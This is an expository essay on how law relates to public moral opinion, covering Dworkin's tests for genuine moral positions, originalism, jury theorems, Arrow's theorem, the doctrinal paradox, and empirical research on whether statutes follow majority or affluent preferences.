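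People use terms like "moral position" in two senses. One covers whatever attitudes a group has, as when a historian describes the morality of Nazi Germany. The other covers only convictions that deserve some respect even if they are mistaken, and excludes prejudices and matters of taste. Dworkin imagines a man who plans to vote against a candidate for being homosexual, and a friend who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality. If the man can show that he holds a moral position in the second sense, the friend may still think him a puritan, but will accept that he has a right to vote on that basis.

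To show this, the man must first give a reason. He doesn't need a theory, only some feature of homosexuality that he thinks makes it wrong. Dworkin excludes four kinds of reason:

1. **Prejudice.** The man may not think less of people for a trait they can't help, such as their race or sex. "They aren't real men" fails for this reason.
2. **Personal emotional reaction.** "They make me sick" fails because a moral position is supposed to justify the feeling. If he can't explain a strong feeling, he has something more like a phobia.
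3. **Rationalisation.** He may not rely on a factual claim so implausible that it falls below the standards of evidence he applies elsewhere. Dworkin's example is the claim that homosexual acts weaken the body.
4. **Parroting.** "Everyone knows it's a sin" only reports what other people believe. He may have learned his reason from others, but he has to hold it himself.

A reason that survives will rest on some general principle, which the man has to accept sincerely and consistently. If his reason is that the Bible condemns homosexuality, he has to treat biblical commands as binding in general. If he has no objection to sex outside marriage, he needs to explain the exception. He might say that most people now accept sex outside marriage, but unless he really believes that wrong acts become right when they become common, he can't claim to be following the Bible.

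He could instead say that homosexuality is self-evidently wrong. Dworkin allows that people can hold a moral position this way, since most people can't say why needless cruelty is wrong. But calling an act wrong in itself is also giving a reason, and that reason has to fit the man's other beliefs about what kinds of act can be wrong in themselves. If he said the same of swimming or photography, people would call him arbitrary.

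People will disagree about who passes these tests. Dworkin replies that people also disagree about who is jealous, and nobody concludes that jealousy doesn't exist.

Dworkin addressed the tests to legislators. A legislator who believes there is a moral consensus should look at the arguments in newspapers, speeches and voters' letters, and work out which rest on prejudice or rationalisation. He may then find there is no moral consensus to enforce, as Dworkin thought would happen with homosexuality. Dworkin denied that this legislator is an elitist. He argued that most people already accept that prejudice and personal dislike can't justify restricting someone else's freedom, so the legislator is enforcing a more basic part of their own morality.

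The tests apply to people's reasons, so they are hard to use on a policy that people support for different reasons. Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* compares people who would ban abortion because they believe life begins at conception with those who would ban it because they think women are fit only for housework and pregnancy. If 70% of voters want a ban and half of those supporters hold the second view, only 35% of voters want it on moral grounds. Dworkin accepts that a legislator can't question citizens one by one, so the legislator would have to guess such figures from public debate.

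American judges have also filtered public moral opinion, though more crudely. Shafer (2025), in *The Forbidden While Inescapable Law-Morality Relation*, traces this practice to a 1973 case about food stamps. Congress had limited the stamps to households of relatives to exclude hippie communes, and the Supreme Court held that a bare wish to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate reason for a law. In 2013, the Court used similar reasoning to strike down a federal statute that defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. Shafer complains that the justices treated a moral view with centuries of law behind it as mere spite.

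Dworkin's tests are fairer than that, because a sincere and consistent religious believer can pass them. But anyone who applies them has to rely on their own idea of what counts as prejudice, and Dworkin admits that a legislator who shares a popular belief is unlikely to question it. A legislator using the tests is therefore likely to catch other people's prejudices more often than his own.

### Fixed meaning

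Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice from 1986 to 2016, thought judges should ignore moral change altogether. In *Originalism*, Scalia (1989) defends reading the constitution according to the meaning it had when people adopted it. He argues that judges have the power to strike down statutes only because the constitution is a law, with a fixed meaning that lawyers know how to look for. If it were an invitation to apply society's current values, there would be no reason to address it to courts, since a legislature can express those values much better. Legislators can therefore respond to moral change by passing statutes, and if the constitution forbids those statutes, the people have to amend it.

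Scalia thinks his opponents agree only that he is wrong. He asks whether judges should take society's fundamental values from Locke, Rawls or the latest Gallup poll.

He also warns that rights can shrink if judges update them. In 1988, the Court ruled that a trial judge had violated a man's constitutional right to confront witnesses by letting two girls testify against him from behind a screen. Americans today may well worry more about distress to child witnesses than Americans did in 1791. If judges followed that change in values, they could decide that the right no longer applies in such cases.

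Finding the original meaning can be very hard. Scalia's model for doing it was a 1926 opinion by Chief Justice Taft on the President's power to dismiss officials. That opinion took nearly three years and ran to seventy pages, and Scalia thought a perfect job might take thirty years and 7,000 pages. He complained that the Court rejected Taft's analysis in 1935 without historical support. The Court overruled that 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

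Scalia also conceded that originalism can be too severe, since it might permit practices that people once accepted and now find inhumane. He could not imagine himself, or any other federal judge, upholding a law that punished people by flogging. But a judge who makes that exception is following present moral opinion.

A constitution with a fixed meaning also contains plenty of public morality, but it is the morality of the people who ratified the text. In 1788, nearly all women and enslaved people had no say in ratification. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a large majority can want a change for decades without getting it.

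In *Judicial Value Judgments and the Common Good*, Bradley shares Scalia's originalism but denies that it lets judges avoid moral judgements, since the constitution forbids "excessive" bail, "cruel and unusual" punishments and "unreasonable" searches. At his confirmation hearing in 2005, Chief Justice John Roberts compared judges to umpires calling balls and strikes, which Bradley calls ridiculous. He finds the same pretence among liberals such as Justice Elena Kagan, who told senators that judging is "law all the way down".

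Scalia's best answer is that originalism is, in the words of his lecture's subtitle, "The Lesser Evil". He thought judges are always tempted to mistake their own preferences for the law. If they have to answer a historical question, critics at least have some evidence to check their answers against.

### Moral continuity

Bradley thinks judges should rely on true principles of justice when they have to make new law. Shafer argues more broadly that law has a duty to preserve the moral order it has inherited. He thinks legal rules depend on one another, and borrows from Waldron the idea of an archetype, a rule that sums up the point of a whole area of law. In his view, marriage between a man and a woman was the archetype of family law, and the rules on adultery, parentage and incest took their sense from it. The Supreme Court opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2015, and Shafer expects the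 other rules to change too. His examples include a 2017 model law on parentage that eight states have enacted. Under most of its rules, gender doesn't affect whether someone becomes a legal parent.

Shafer mostly wants to shield this order from the Supreme Court, which he accuses of feigning neutrality about morality. In a 1991 case, for instance, Justice David Souter voted to uphold Indiana's ban on public nudity because nude dancing clubs attract prostitution and assaults, and he declined to rely on society's moral views. Shafer asks why the state may object to prostitution if moral disapproval isn't a good enough reason. If the answer is that prostitution causes some further harm, he can ask the same question about that harm.

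This is a good argument against judges who claim to have no moral views, but it doesn't support letting voters settle such questions however they like. Although Shafer welcomes the 2022 decision that returned abortion to the state legislatures, he regards the traditional legal standards on sex, reproduction and the family as obligatory. By his argument, a majority that voted for same-sex marriage would be making the same mistake as the Court.

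An argument from coherence can also protect an unjust order. Bans on interracial marriage were part of family law in many American states until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1967, and they affected inheritance and the legal status of children. Shafer could reply that these bans never belonged to the true moral order. But then his case depends on which moral views are true, and a view's age or fit with other rules adds little support. He does show that changing a central rule puts pressure on others. He also predicts chaos in the community, but his evidence is mostly of further changes to legal rules.

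### Predictability and codes of conduct

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king who fails to make law in eight ways. Some of his rules are secret, some are retroactive, and he changes others so often that his subjects can't plan around them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a similar list of requirements in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), based on the idea that law must be able to guide people's behaviour. He included independent courts because people can't guide themselves by a statute if judges decide cases on some other basis.

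These arguments support shielding the application of law much more than its content. Voters can demand ten years for burglary, and legislators can impose it from next January. But a judge who imposed ten years for a burglary committed last month, to satisfy a crowd outside the court, would be punishing the burglar under a rule he could not have known. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for both good and bad purposes. He accepted that a legal system based on racial segregation could satisfy the requirements of the rule of law.

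Codes of judicial conduct require judges to resist public pressure. The American Bar Association's model code has the same rule as Indiana's against being swayed by "public clamor", and it also requires judges to apply laws they disapprove of. So a judge must ignore public demands for a harsher sentence than the law allows, but must normally apply a harsh statute that the public's representatives have passed.

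Practising lawyers and prosecutors have similar norms. Under the association's rules for lawyers, representing a client does not count as endorsing the client's moral views, which gives lawyers some defence against criticism when they represent someone the public hates. In England and Wales, the code for Crown Prosecutors forbids them to let improper pressure from any source affect their decisions.

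Elections make these duties harder to keep. The model code bars judicial candidates from promising to decide particular issues in a particular way. Minnesota also forbade them to announce their views on disputed legal issues, until the Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2002 as a violation of free speech. A candidate may now tell voters what she thinks about abortion, but once elected she must decide abortion cases without regard to how they will react.

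### Expert control of criminal policy

Rachel Barkow, a law professor who served on the U.S. Sentencing Commission, argues in *Prisoners of Politics* (2019) that American voters and politicians make criminal policy badly. A shocking crime leads to a harsher law, and hardly anyone checks whether the law reduces crime. Some harsh policies may even increase it, for instance if people leave prison with no job prospects. Legislators let expert agencies work out the details of pollution and drug safety policy. Barkow would give such agencies a much larger role in criminal policy too, and she would limit prosecutors' power.

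Kleinfeld would trust lay people instead. The legal scholar John Rappaport compares lay people with professionals in *Some Doubts About "Democratizing" Criminal Justice* (2020) and finds little support for the hope that lay people would be more lenient or treat racial groups more equally. This supports Barkow's view over Kleinfeld's, but it doesn't show that experts would do well. American prosecutors are trained professionals, and Barkow thinks they are a large part of the problem.

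Some questions about punishment also have no technical answer. Research might show that the last five years of a ten-year sentence prevent hardly any burglaries, but it can't show what a burglar deserves. Robinson and Darley would consult ordinary people on that question.

The aims of punishment are hard to separate from the means, so legislators would struggle to set the aims and leave the means to experts. The 2025 dispute over the Sentencing Council for England and Wales was partly about whether courts should normally order a background report before sentencing someone from an ethnic minority. The council thought this would give judges better information, while ministers saw it as unequal treatment.

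### Whose values professionals bring

Critics of insulation suspect that professionals will put the values of their own class into the law. Scalia made this charge in his dissent from the 2015 same-sex marriage decision, pointing out that all nine justices had studied law at Harvard or Yale and that none was an evangelical Christian. Bradley quotes a more general version from 1958 by Learned Hand, a federal judge. Hand thought that judges who strike down a law are usually acting on personal preference, and that they quite innocently disguise this with words like "arbitrary" and "unreasonable".

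Those who want to shield law from public opinion can answer that elected politicians aren't typical of the public either. Lawyers and rich people hold a far larger share of seats in Congress than their share of the population. But voters can remove legislators whose values they reject.

Appointing a wider range of people may help. When Parliament created the Sentencing Council in 2009, it reserved six of the fourteen seats for people from outside the judiciary, with experience in fields such as policing or the welfare of victims. But most people with such experience are professionals too.

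Another defence is that judges have to publish their reasons and work with precedents that many other judges wrote, so critics can spot a preference that has no legal support. This works fairly well in disputes about contracts or evidence, where lawyers largely agree on what counts as support, but much less well in disputes about marriage. In Obergefell v. Hodges (2015), the US Supreme Court split five to four on same-sex marriage, and both sides published long, careful opinions, although all nine justices had attended Harvard or Yale law school.

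## How votes and rulings could add up values, and where the sum fails

The justices settled Obergefell v. Hodges by counting votes, as legislators and voters do. Some theorists think people can learn from the result of a vote what others approve of, or which answer to a hard question is probably right. Others have found that counting votes can produce a law that most people oppose, or no stable result.

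### What people can infer from a statute

The American legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000), in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law*, explains how a statute might change behaviour even if nobody enforces it. Take a man who smokes in restaurants:

1. He wants other people's approval, or at least wants to avoid their disapproval.
2. He doesn't know how many diners object to smoke, because most of those who do keep quiet.
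3. Members of the town council have a better idea. They hear complaints, and they may lose their seats if they misjudge what voters think.
4. When the council bans smoking in restaurants, he can infer that more people object than he had thought.
5. He stops, although no inspector ever visits.

McAdams meant this to explain why people obey law. Others have since used it to argue that a reader, or an AI system, could learn a society's values from its statutes.

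How much the smoker learns depends on why he thinks council members vote as they do. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that most residents object, and that the council would pass a ban 80% of the time if they did and 20% of the time if they didn't. After a ban, he should think it 80% likely that most residents object. But McAdams recognises that people learn little from a statute if they believe special interests control the legislature. If the smoker thinks a lobby usually gets its way, he might instead put the chance of a ban at 60% if most residents object and 50% if they don't. The ban should then raise his estimate only to about 55%.

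A law also becomes weaker evidence of a society's values as it ages. A ban from 1920 is evidence about voters in 1920, and it may have survived only because no legislator has bothered to repeal it. The absence of a ban is poor evidence of approval. Hardly any legislature punishes people for letting down a friend, but that doesn't mean people approve of it.

People seem to take moral cues from law. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people judged an act more wrong once they learned it was illegal. In *Law and Norms* (2023), Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger ran experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China on actions whose legality depends on a threshold, and found that the law itself influenced social norms about them. In *Shaping societal norms*, Chen and Yeh had data entry workers transcribe news reports of American court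 rulings on obscenity. Workers who happened to get the progressive rulings became more liberal about sex and changed their view of what other people accept, but reported no change in their own behaviour.

Those rulings came from courts, so the workers weren't reacting to legislators' sense of what voters want. People may defer to law, whoever makes it. That makes it hard to use law as evidence of values. If a smoking ban makes people disapprove of smoking, a survey ten years later will show that law and opinion match, even if most people had no objection to smoking when the ban passed.

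### The Condorcet jury theorem

McAdams's council members know more about voters' attitudes than the smoker does. Another argument works even if lawmakers know no more than anyone else. It relies on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Suppose a group of three or more people votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of voting for the correct option. Members vote independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

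The arithmetic is easy to check for three voters who are each right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For any odd number of voters *n*, the probability is

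P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. With 101 voters who are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right with probability of about 0.84. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is above 0.99.

The effect reverses when each voter's chance of being right is below one half. If each of the 101 voters is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Edelman (2002), in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, points out that Condorcet saw this danger. He thought that in an unevenly educated society, less enlightened people had good reason to submit to the decisions of a better-informed assembly.

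In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) apply the theorem to legislatures, using a ban on smoking in public as their example. Suppose each of 101 legislators has different evidence about second-hand smoke and a 55% chance of judging correctly whether it is dangerous. A citizen with equally good evidence has no reason to trust any one of them more than herself. But if she thought the two answers equally likely and then sees that most legislators consider smoke dangerous, she should become about 84% confident that it is. She may then stop smoking around her children without fear of a fine. Dharmapala and McAdams first assume that legislators vote for what they believe, then consider lobbying and votes cast to look good.

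It isn't clear that citizens reason like this. *Is there an "informative" function of law?* (Tena-Sánchez and León, 2018) reports an online experiment with 505 people, who were told that three out of four studies linked heavy exposure to LED lights to eye damage. Some were also told that a group acting as legislators had passed or rejected a ban on the lights, either after reading a report that settled the question or after guessing what the report would show. Participants then rated the risk of cataracts on a five-point scale. The average was 1.73 for people who heard about no vote, 1.97 after a ban by legislators who had guessed, and 1.98 after a ban by legislators who had read the report. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the effect of a ban was significant when the researchers combined the two groups. A vote against a ban had no significant effect.

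People who weighed the legislators' evidence should have reacted more strongly to those who had read the report. But the experiment may have been an unfair test of the theory. If the legislators who were guessing had seen only the same summary of four studies as everyone else, their votes added almost no new evidence, so a careful participant had little reason to change her mind.

Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, two American legal scholars, applied the theorem to legal borrowing in "The Law of Other States" (2006). If most other states have adopted a rule, a court or legislature facing the same question has some reason to think the rule is good. They say this holds only if the other states' laws reflect a real judgement about the question, the states are similar enough for the same rule to suit them all, and each state decided independently. If Watson is right that societies mostly borrow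 their law, few laws meet the condition of independence.

### Copied votes and shared mistakes

Suppose the 101 legislators belong to three parties of about equal size, and every member votes as the party leader decides. The legislature then has only three independent votes. If each leader is right with probability 0.55, a majority is right with probability 0.57, compared with 0.84 when all 101 members decide independently.

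Banning party discipline wouldn't fully solve this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, a language and ways of thinking. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each voter has a 70% chance of getting those right. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each voter has a 30% chance of being right. A single voter is right 62% of the time. A majority of 101 voters is right about 80% of the time, and so is a majority of a million, because both get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

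A large majority is still better evidence than one person's opinion, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone has the same reason to make. On moral questions, shared reasons may include what people learned as children and which groups they grew up fearing.

### Whether a question of values has a right answer

The theorem applies only if one option is correct before anyone votes. Second-hand smoke is either dangerous or it isn't. But whether to ban smoking also depends on how much smokers' freedom matters compared with other people's health, and it is much less obvious that that question has a correct answer.

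If moral questions have correct answers, the theorem could apply to them, but someone would still have to show that ordinary voters are right about them more than half the time. Edelman gives an example where accuracy is easy to check. The American television programme *Wall Street Week* used to publish ten analysts' stock market forecasts, and after three months viewers could see who had been right. To check legislators' votes on biomedical research in the same way, someone would first have to decide which votes were morally right, which is the question the vote was meant to settle.

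A large majority proves little about whether a moral view is correct. In 1959, about two-thirds of the men who voted in a Swiss national referendum refused women the vote, and in 1971 about two-thirds approved it. If the question has a correct answer that didn't change in those twelve years, one of these majorities was wrong.

The theorem can also be applied to values by defining the right answer as whatever most of the population prefers. Edelman calls this the polling model, and it turns the theorem into a fact about sampling. If 60% of a country supports some kind of medical research and 101 legislators are a random sample of its people, there is about a 98% chance that most of the legislators support it. Their vote is then evidence of what the majority wants, without any assumption that the majority is wise. But real legislators are far from a random sample. A deliberative poll comes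 closer, but its participants change their minds as they deliberate.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller extended the theorem to cases where each voter has their own right answer. Suppose 60% of voters would be better off under a new law and 40% under the old one, and everyone has a 70% chance of recognising which is better for them. The new law's expected share of the vote is then 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), which makes it almost certain to win in a large electorate. So voters who often misjudge their own interests can still produce the result that most of them would choose with full information. But this can fail if one side understands its interests better. If the 60% recognise theirs only 55% of the time and the 40% do so 95% of the time, the new law's expected share falls to 35%.

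Edelman also doubts that the theorem suits appeal courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) had used it to explain why several judges might do better than one. They compared each decision to drawing a marble from a bag in which most marbles are white, with white standing for a correct decision. Edelman replies that a judge who faced the same case again wouldn't draw a new marble. If a court's judges are split by ideology, the result depends on which of them hear the case. A larger panel is more likely to decide as the whole court would, but this is no reason to think the decision is correct.

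### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The jury theorem covers votes between two options, but people often have more than two in mind. Suppose legislators are choosing a standard penalty for first-time burglars, and they fall into three groups of equal size:

- The first group thinks burglary should have serious consequences. It prefers prison, then community service, then making burglars compensate their victims.
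- The second thinks prison turns young offenders into worse ones. It prefers community service, then compensation, then prison.
- The third cares most about victims. It prefers compensation, but if victims get no money it wants them at least to be safe, so it ranks prison above community service.

Two of the three groups of legislators prefer prison to community service, and two of the three prefer community service to compensation. But two of the three also prefer compensation to prison, so the majority preferences form a circle. Whichever penalty the legislature adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. Condorcet also discovered this problem, which political scientists call a majority cycle.

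Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If legislators vote first between prison and community service, prison wins and then loses to compensation. If they start with community service and compensation, community service wins and then loses to prison. If they start with compensation and prison, compensation wins and then loses to community service. The resulting statute is therefore better evidence of the order the chair chose than of which penalty the legislators prefer.

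The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no clever voting method can remove this kind of problem altogether. He considered methods that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce one collective ranking without cycles. He wanted such a method to meet some modest conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
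- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all the conditions. For example, a points system avoids cycles but breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose five people give two points to their favourite penalty, one to the next and none to the last. Three of them rank prison first, community service second and compensation last, while the other two rank community service first, compensation second and prison last. Community service wins with seven points to prison's six. But if someone withdraws compensation, which nobody ranked first, the same five people choose prison by three votes to two.

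Arrow's theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. If legislators disagree only about the length of a prison sentence, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, there is no cycle. When five legislators want one, two, four, eight and ten years, four years beats every other length. Cycles arise only when disagreements don't fit on a single scale, like the one between the legislators who care about victims and the rest. William Riker, an American political scientist, concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the "will of the people" can't be separated from the voting method. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and found hardly any convincing cycles.

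Even without a cycle, the choice of options matters, as it did on Missouri's 2024 abortion ballot.

### The doctrinal paradox

Courts can run into trouble even when only two verdicts are possible. In an example from *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

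| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the verdict, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each issue and then apply the law, the defendant loses, because one majority finds that there was a contract and another finds that it was breached. The majority views contradict one another even though each judge is consistent. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox.

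It also happens in real courts. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that scholars have identified scores of such cases in the U.S. Supreme Court. In one common form, most judges agree on the result, but most also reject each reason for it. Suppose a convicted man should win his appeal if the police either carried out an illegal search or forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the argument about the search, another accepts only the argument about the confession, and a third accepts neither. The man wins two to one, even though two of the three judges reject each argument. In every such case scholars have found, the Supreme Court gave the judgment that most justices voted for, so it was clear who had won. But the scholars agree that these decisions make confusing precedents, because later judges can't tell which reason to follow.

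The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a group in this position should follow its majority's reasons, because members are entitled to contest the principles on which the group acts against them. Kornhauser and Sager reply that this is implausible for many kinds of decision. Three friends can choose a restaurant by majority vote even if one wants good food and another wants a short walk. A preference needs no further defence, while a judgement, such as whether there was a contract, can be mistaken. They think many legislative decisions, such as which projects to fund, are like the choice of restaurant.

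Statutes on moral questions are harder to classify, and their supporters often have different reasons. Suppose a bill that lets doctors help terminally ill patients die passes with 60 votes out of 100. Thirty supporters believe people should control their own deaths, and the other thirty want to spare patients severe pain. Only the first thirty would extend the right to a patient who is in no pain, but someone reading the statute might conclude that the legislature as a whole values control over one's own death and would extend it too.

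### Strong and weak preferences

An ordinary vote shows which side people are on but not how much they care. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on whether to stop a small congregation from ringing its bell at dawn. Sixty residents find the bell slightly annoying, while forty consider ringing it a religious duty. The ban passes 60 to 40. If the ban is worth one point to each person in the majority and takes five points from each person in the minority, the town gains 60 points and loses 200.

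However, nobody can measure these points, and if the council asked residents to score their own feelings, both sides would have a reason to exaggerate. Arrow's methods avoid this problem by using only rankings, which leave out how strongly residents feel.

Politicians do informally take account of how strongly people feel. A legislator who cares deeply about the bell can promise to vote for a colleague's bridge in return for support. People can also show that they care by giving up time to campaign or protest. But these methods reward money and good organisation as well as strong feeling. If a tariff earns one company millions and costs each household two dollars a year, the company will hire lobbyists and the households won't notice.

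Quadratic voting, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed, is a more formal solution. Each voter gets a fixed number of tokens, and the votes they cast on a question use up the square of that number in tokens. With 100 tokens, a voter can cast ten votes on a single bill or five votes on each of four bills. A voter who exaggerates how much one question matters to them therefore has fewer tokens left for the others. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a version of it to rank bills competing for money.

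Counting strength of feeling protects the congregation but wouldn't always protect minorities. On the island that bars sect members from teaching, people who loathe the sect would have more influence than people who only slightly distrust it. Counting strength of feeling also conflicts with Waldron's argument that citizens who disagree about rights are entitled to have their opinions count equally.

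### Thresholds and vetoes

Suppose 58% of a state's voters want to legalise assisted dying, which the state constitution forbids. An amendment needs 60%, so the reform fails. In a neighbouring state where opinion is divided the same way, the constitution already permits assisted dying, and the 42% who oppose it can't change that either. The two states have opposite laws, although their people have the same values, because their constitutions were different to begin with.

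When a change needs 60% of the vote, an existing rule survives if more than 40% of voters support it. A successful amendment is therefore much better evidence of public values than an old rule that opponents have failed to remove.

Thresholds can also hide changes in opinion. Suppose a legislature needs 60% of its members to change the minimum wage, which is $11. Forty per cent of members want less than $10, another 40% want more than $13, and the rest are in between. Support for raising the wage is between 40% and 60%, as is support for lowering it, so neither side can change it. The typical member's preference could rise from $10.50 to $12.50 without changing the law.

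Most statutes also have to get past several people or bodies that can block them. In the United States, a committee may block a federal bill before it reaches a vote in the full chamber. The bill then needs the support of both houses of Congress, followed by the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Suppose four bodies each independently have an 80% chance of approving a popular bill. The bill gets past all four only 41% of the time. In practice their decisions are connected, especially when one party controls several of them. Still, these chances to block a bill may help explain why Lax and Phillips found that state policies matched the majority's wishes only half the time.

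A slow procedure gives public anger time to fade, as Devlin recommended, but it also delays a reform that most people have wanted for twenty years.

### The common law as a slow sum

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges have built up much of the law on accidents and contracts case by case. Suppose a guest trips on a loose stair and sues the host. The judge decides that the host should have repaired the stair or given a warning. Later judges hear from a guest who was drunk, a guest who ignored a warning and a child who had climbed in through a window. They follow the earlier ruling, limit it or refuse to extend it. After fifty years, these many judgements about particular accidents have combined into a fairly detailed rule about what people owe their visitors.

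This process has some advantages over a single vote. Judges see the facts of real disputes, which legislators may not have imagined, and they can correct a mistake without rewriting the whole rule. In the United States, juries often decide whether someone acted as a reasonable person would, so ordinary people's ideas about carelessness affect the results too.

But judges who follow precedent don't decide independently. Suppose 51 judges face the same question, and each would answer it correctly with probability 0.6. If they all decide for themselves, the probability that the majority is right is about 0.93. If one judge decides and the other 50 follow, all 51 rulings agree, but the probability that they are right is still 0.6. A long line of cases may therefore reflect little more than the opinion of the judge who decided the first one.

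In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking*, Stearns argues that the theorem has little or no role in courts where judges deliberate together and expect to set precedents. These judges are partly making policy, so it makes less sense to call their decisions accurate or inaccurate. He thinks the theorem suits trial courts better, because judges who don't expect to set a precedent are more likely to take their answer from existing legal texts.

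The common law also leaves out every dispute that never reaches a judge. Suppose that of 1,000 guests who hurt themselves, 700 never complain, 280 settle with the host or an insurer, and 20 go to court. Those 20 aren't typical. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued in "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation" (1984) that people usually settle when both sides can predict the result, so the cases that go to trial tend to be the close ones. Norms that nearly everyone accepts and follows rarely produce a ruling, so someone reading judgments would learn much more about the moral questions a society's people are unsure of than about what they agree on.

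Selection could also improve the law. Priest and the economist Paul Rubin argued separately in 1977 that bad rules cost people more and so lead to more lawsuits, which give judges more chances to change the rules. But that works only if the people who bear the cost can afford to sue and each loses enough to make suing worthwhile.

Some parties can also choose which cases judges see. In "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter contrasted people who go to court once with organisations that go regularly. Someone with a single claim mostly wants to win it, while an insurance company also cares about the rule that will apply to its next thousand claims. The company can settle generously with the child with a broken leg and fight the drunk guest's claim, so that judges develop the rule from cases like the guest's.

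## Whether statutes follow public opinion

An insurance company that can influence case law can also lobby the legislators who write statutes. Political scientists have tried to measure whose wishes end up in legislation, usually by comparing opinion polls with what governments later did. Their answers differ partly because some measure responsiveness and others congruence.

### Whose preferences predict policy

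The American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known measurement in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. Gilens had used respondents' incomes to estimate support for each proposal at the median income and at the 90th percentile. People at the 90th percentile are well off, but most are far from very rich. Gilens and Page also recorded which side the big interest groups took.

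Gilens and Page tested whether policy responds to public preferences. When they looked only at middle-income Americans, popular proposals passed more often. But once they accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups, middle-income support made almost no difference. A proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many middle-income people favoured it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from about 18% to about 45%.

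Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to measure congruence. They found that majorities of the middle and the rich (again, people at the 90th percentile) were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. Proposals on which the two groups agree can't show whose preferences policy follows, so they looked at the other 185. The rich got their way on 98 of these and the middle on 87, a gap small enough to be chance. But the rich had more success in getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the rich favoured and the middle opposed, and 26% of those that the middle favoured and the rich opposed.

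The two results are compatible. Among proposals favoured by majorities of both the rich and middle-income people, the government adopted 44% of those that the rich liked more and 35% of those that middle-income people liked more. Stronger support among the rich was therefore associated with adoption even when the majorities agreed. Gilens and Page's method captures this association, which a count of who wins disagreements excludes.

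Gilens and Page point out that ordinary citizens may often get what they want only because richer people want it too. That should worry anyone who, like Waldron, thinks citizens are entitled to an equal say. But someone who reads statutes to find out what most people value only needs the statutes to match public opinion, for whatever reason.

The poor fared worse. The government adopted 13 of the 70 changes that had majority support only among the poor (19%), a rate no higher than for changes that none of the three groups wanted (24%). The policies that the rich won were not always conservative. For example, the government widened access to the abortion pill RU-486, a change that most of the rich favoured and most of the middle opposed.

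Party may explain some of the apparent influence of money. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer examined 49 U.S. Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 in *The Party or the Purse?* (2019) and concluded that other researchers had overstated the influence of the rich. Democratic senators more often sided with the poor and Republican senators with the rich, but Republicans did so mainly when their own party's voters agreed with the rich.

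Germany shows a similar tilt, although private donations matter far less in its politics than in American politics, so campaign money can't be the whole explanation either. *Not Just Money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer 2021) compared responses to several hundred survey questions from 1980 to 2013 with later political decisions. The decisions followed the preferences of people in higher-status occupations much more closely than those of workers.

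### How often policy matches the majority

Few pollsters ask about specific policies in every American state, so Lax and Phillips had to estimate state opinion from national surveys. They worked out how views on a policy vary with age, sex, race, education and home state, then weighted each group by its share of the state's population. State policies matched the majority view only half the time, partly because they followed the state's general ideology and ruling party too closely. Laws were more conservative than people wanted in conservative states and more liberal than they wanted in liberal ones.

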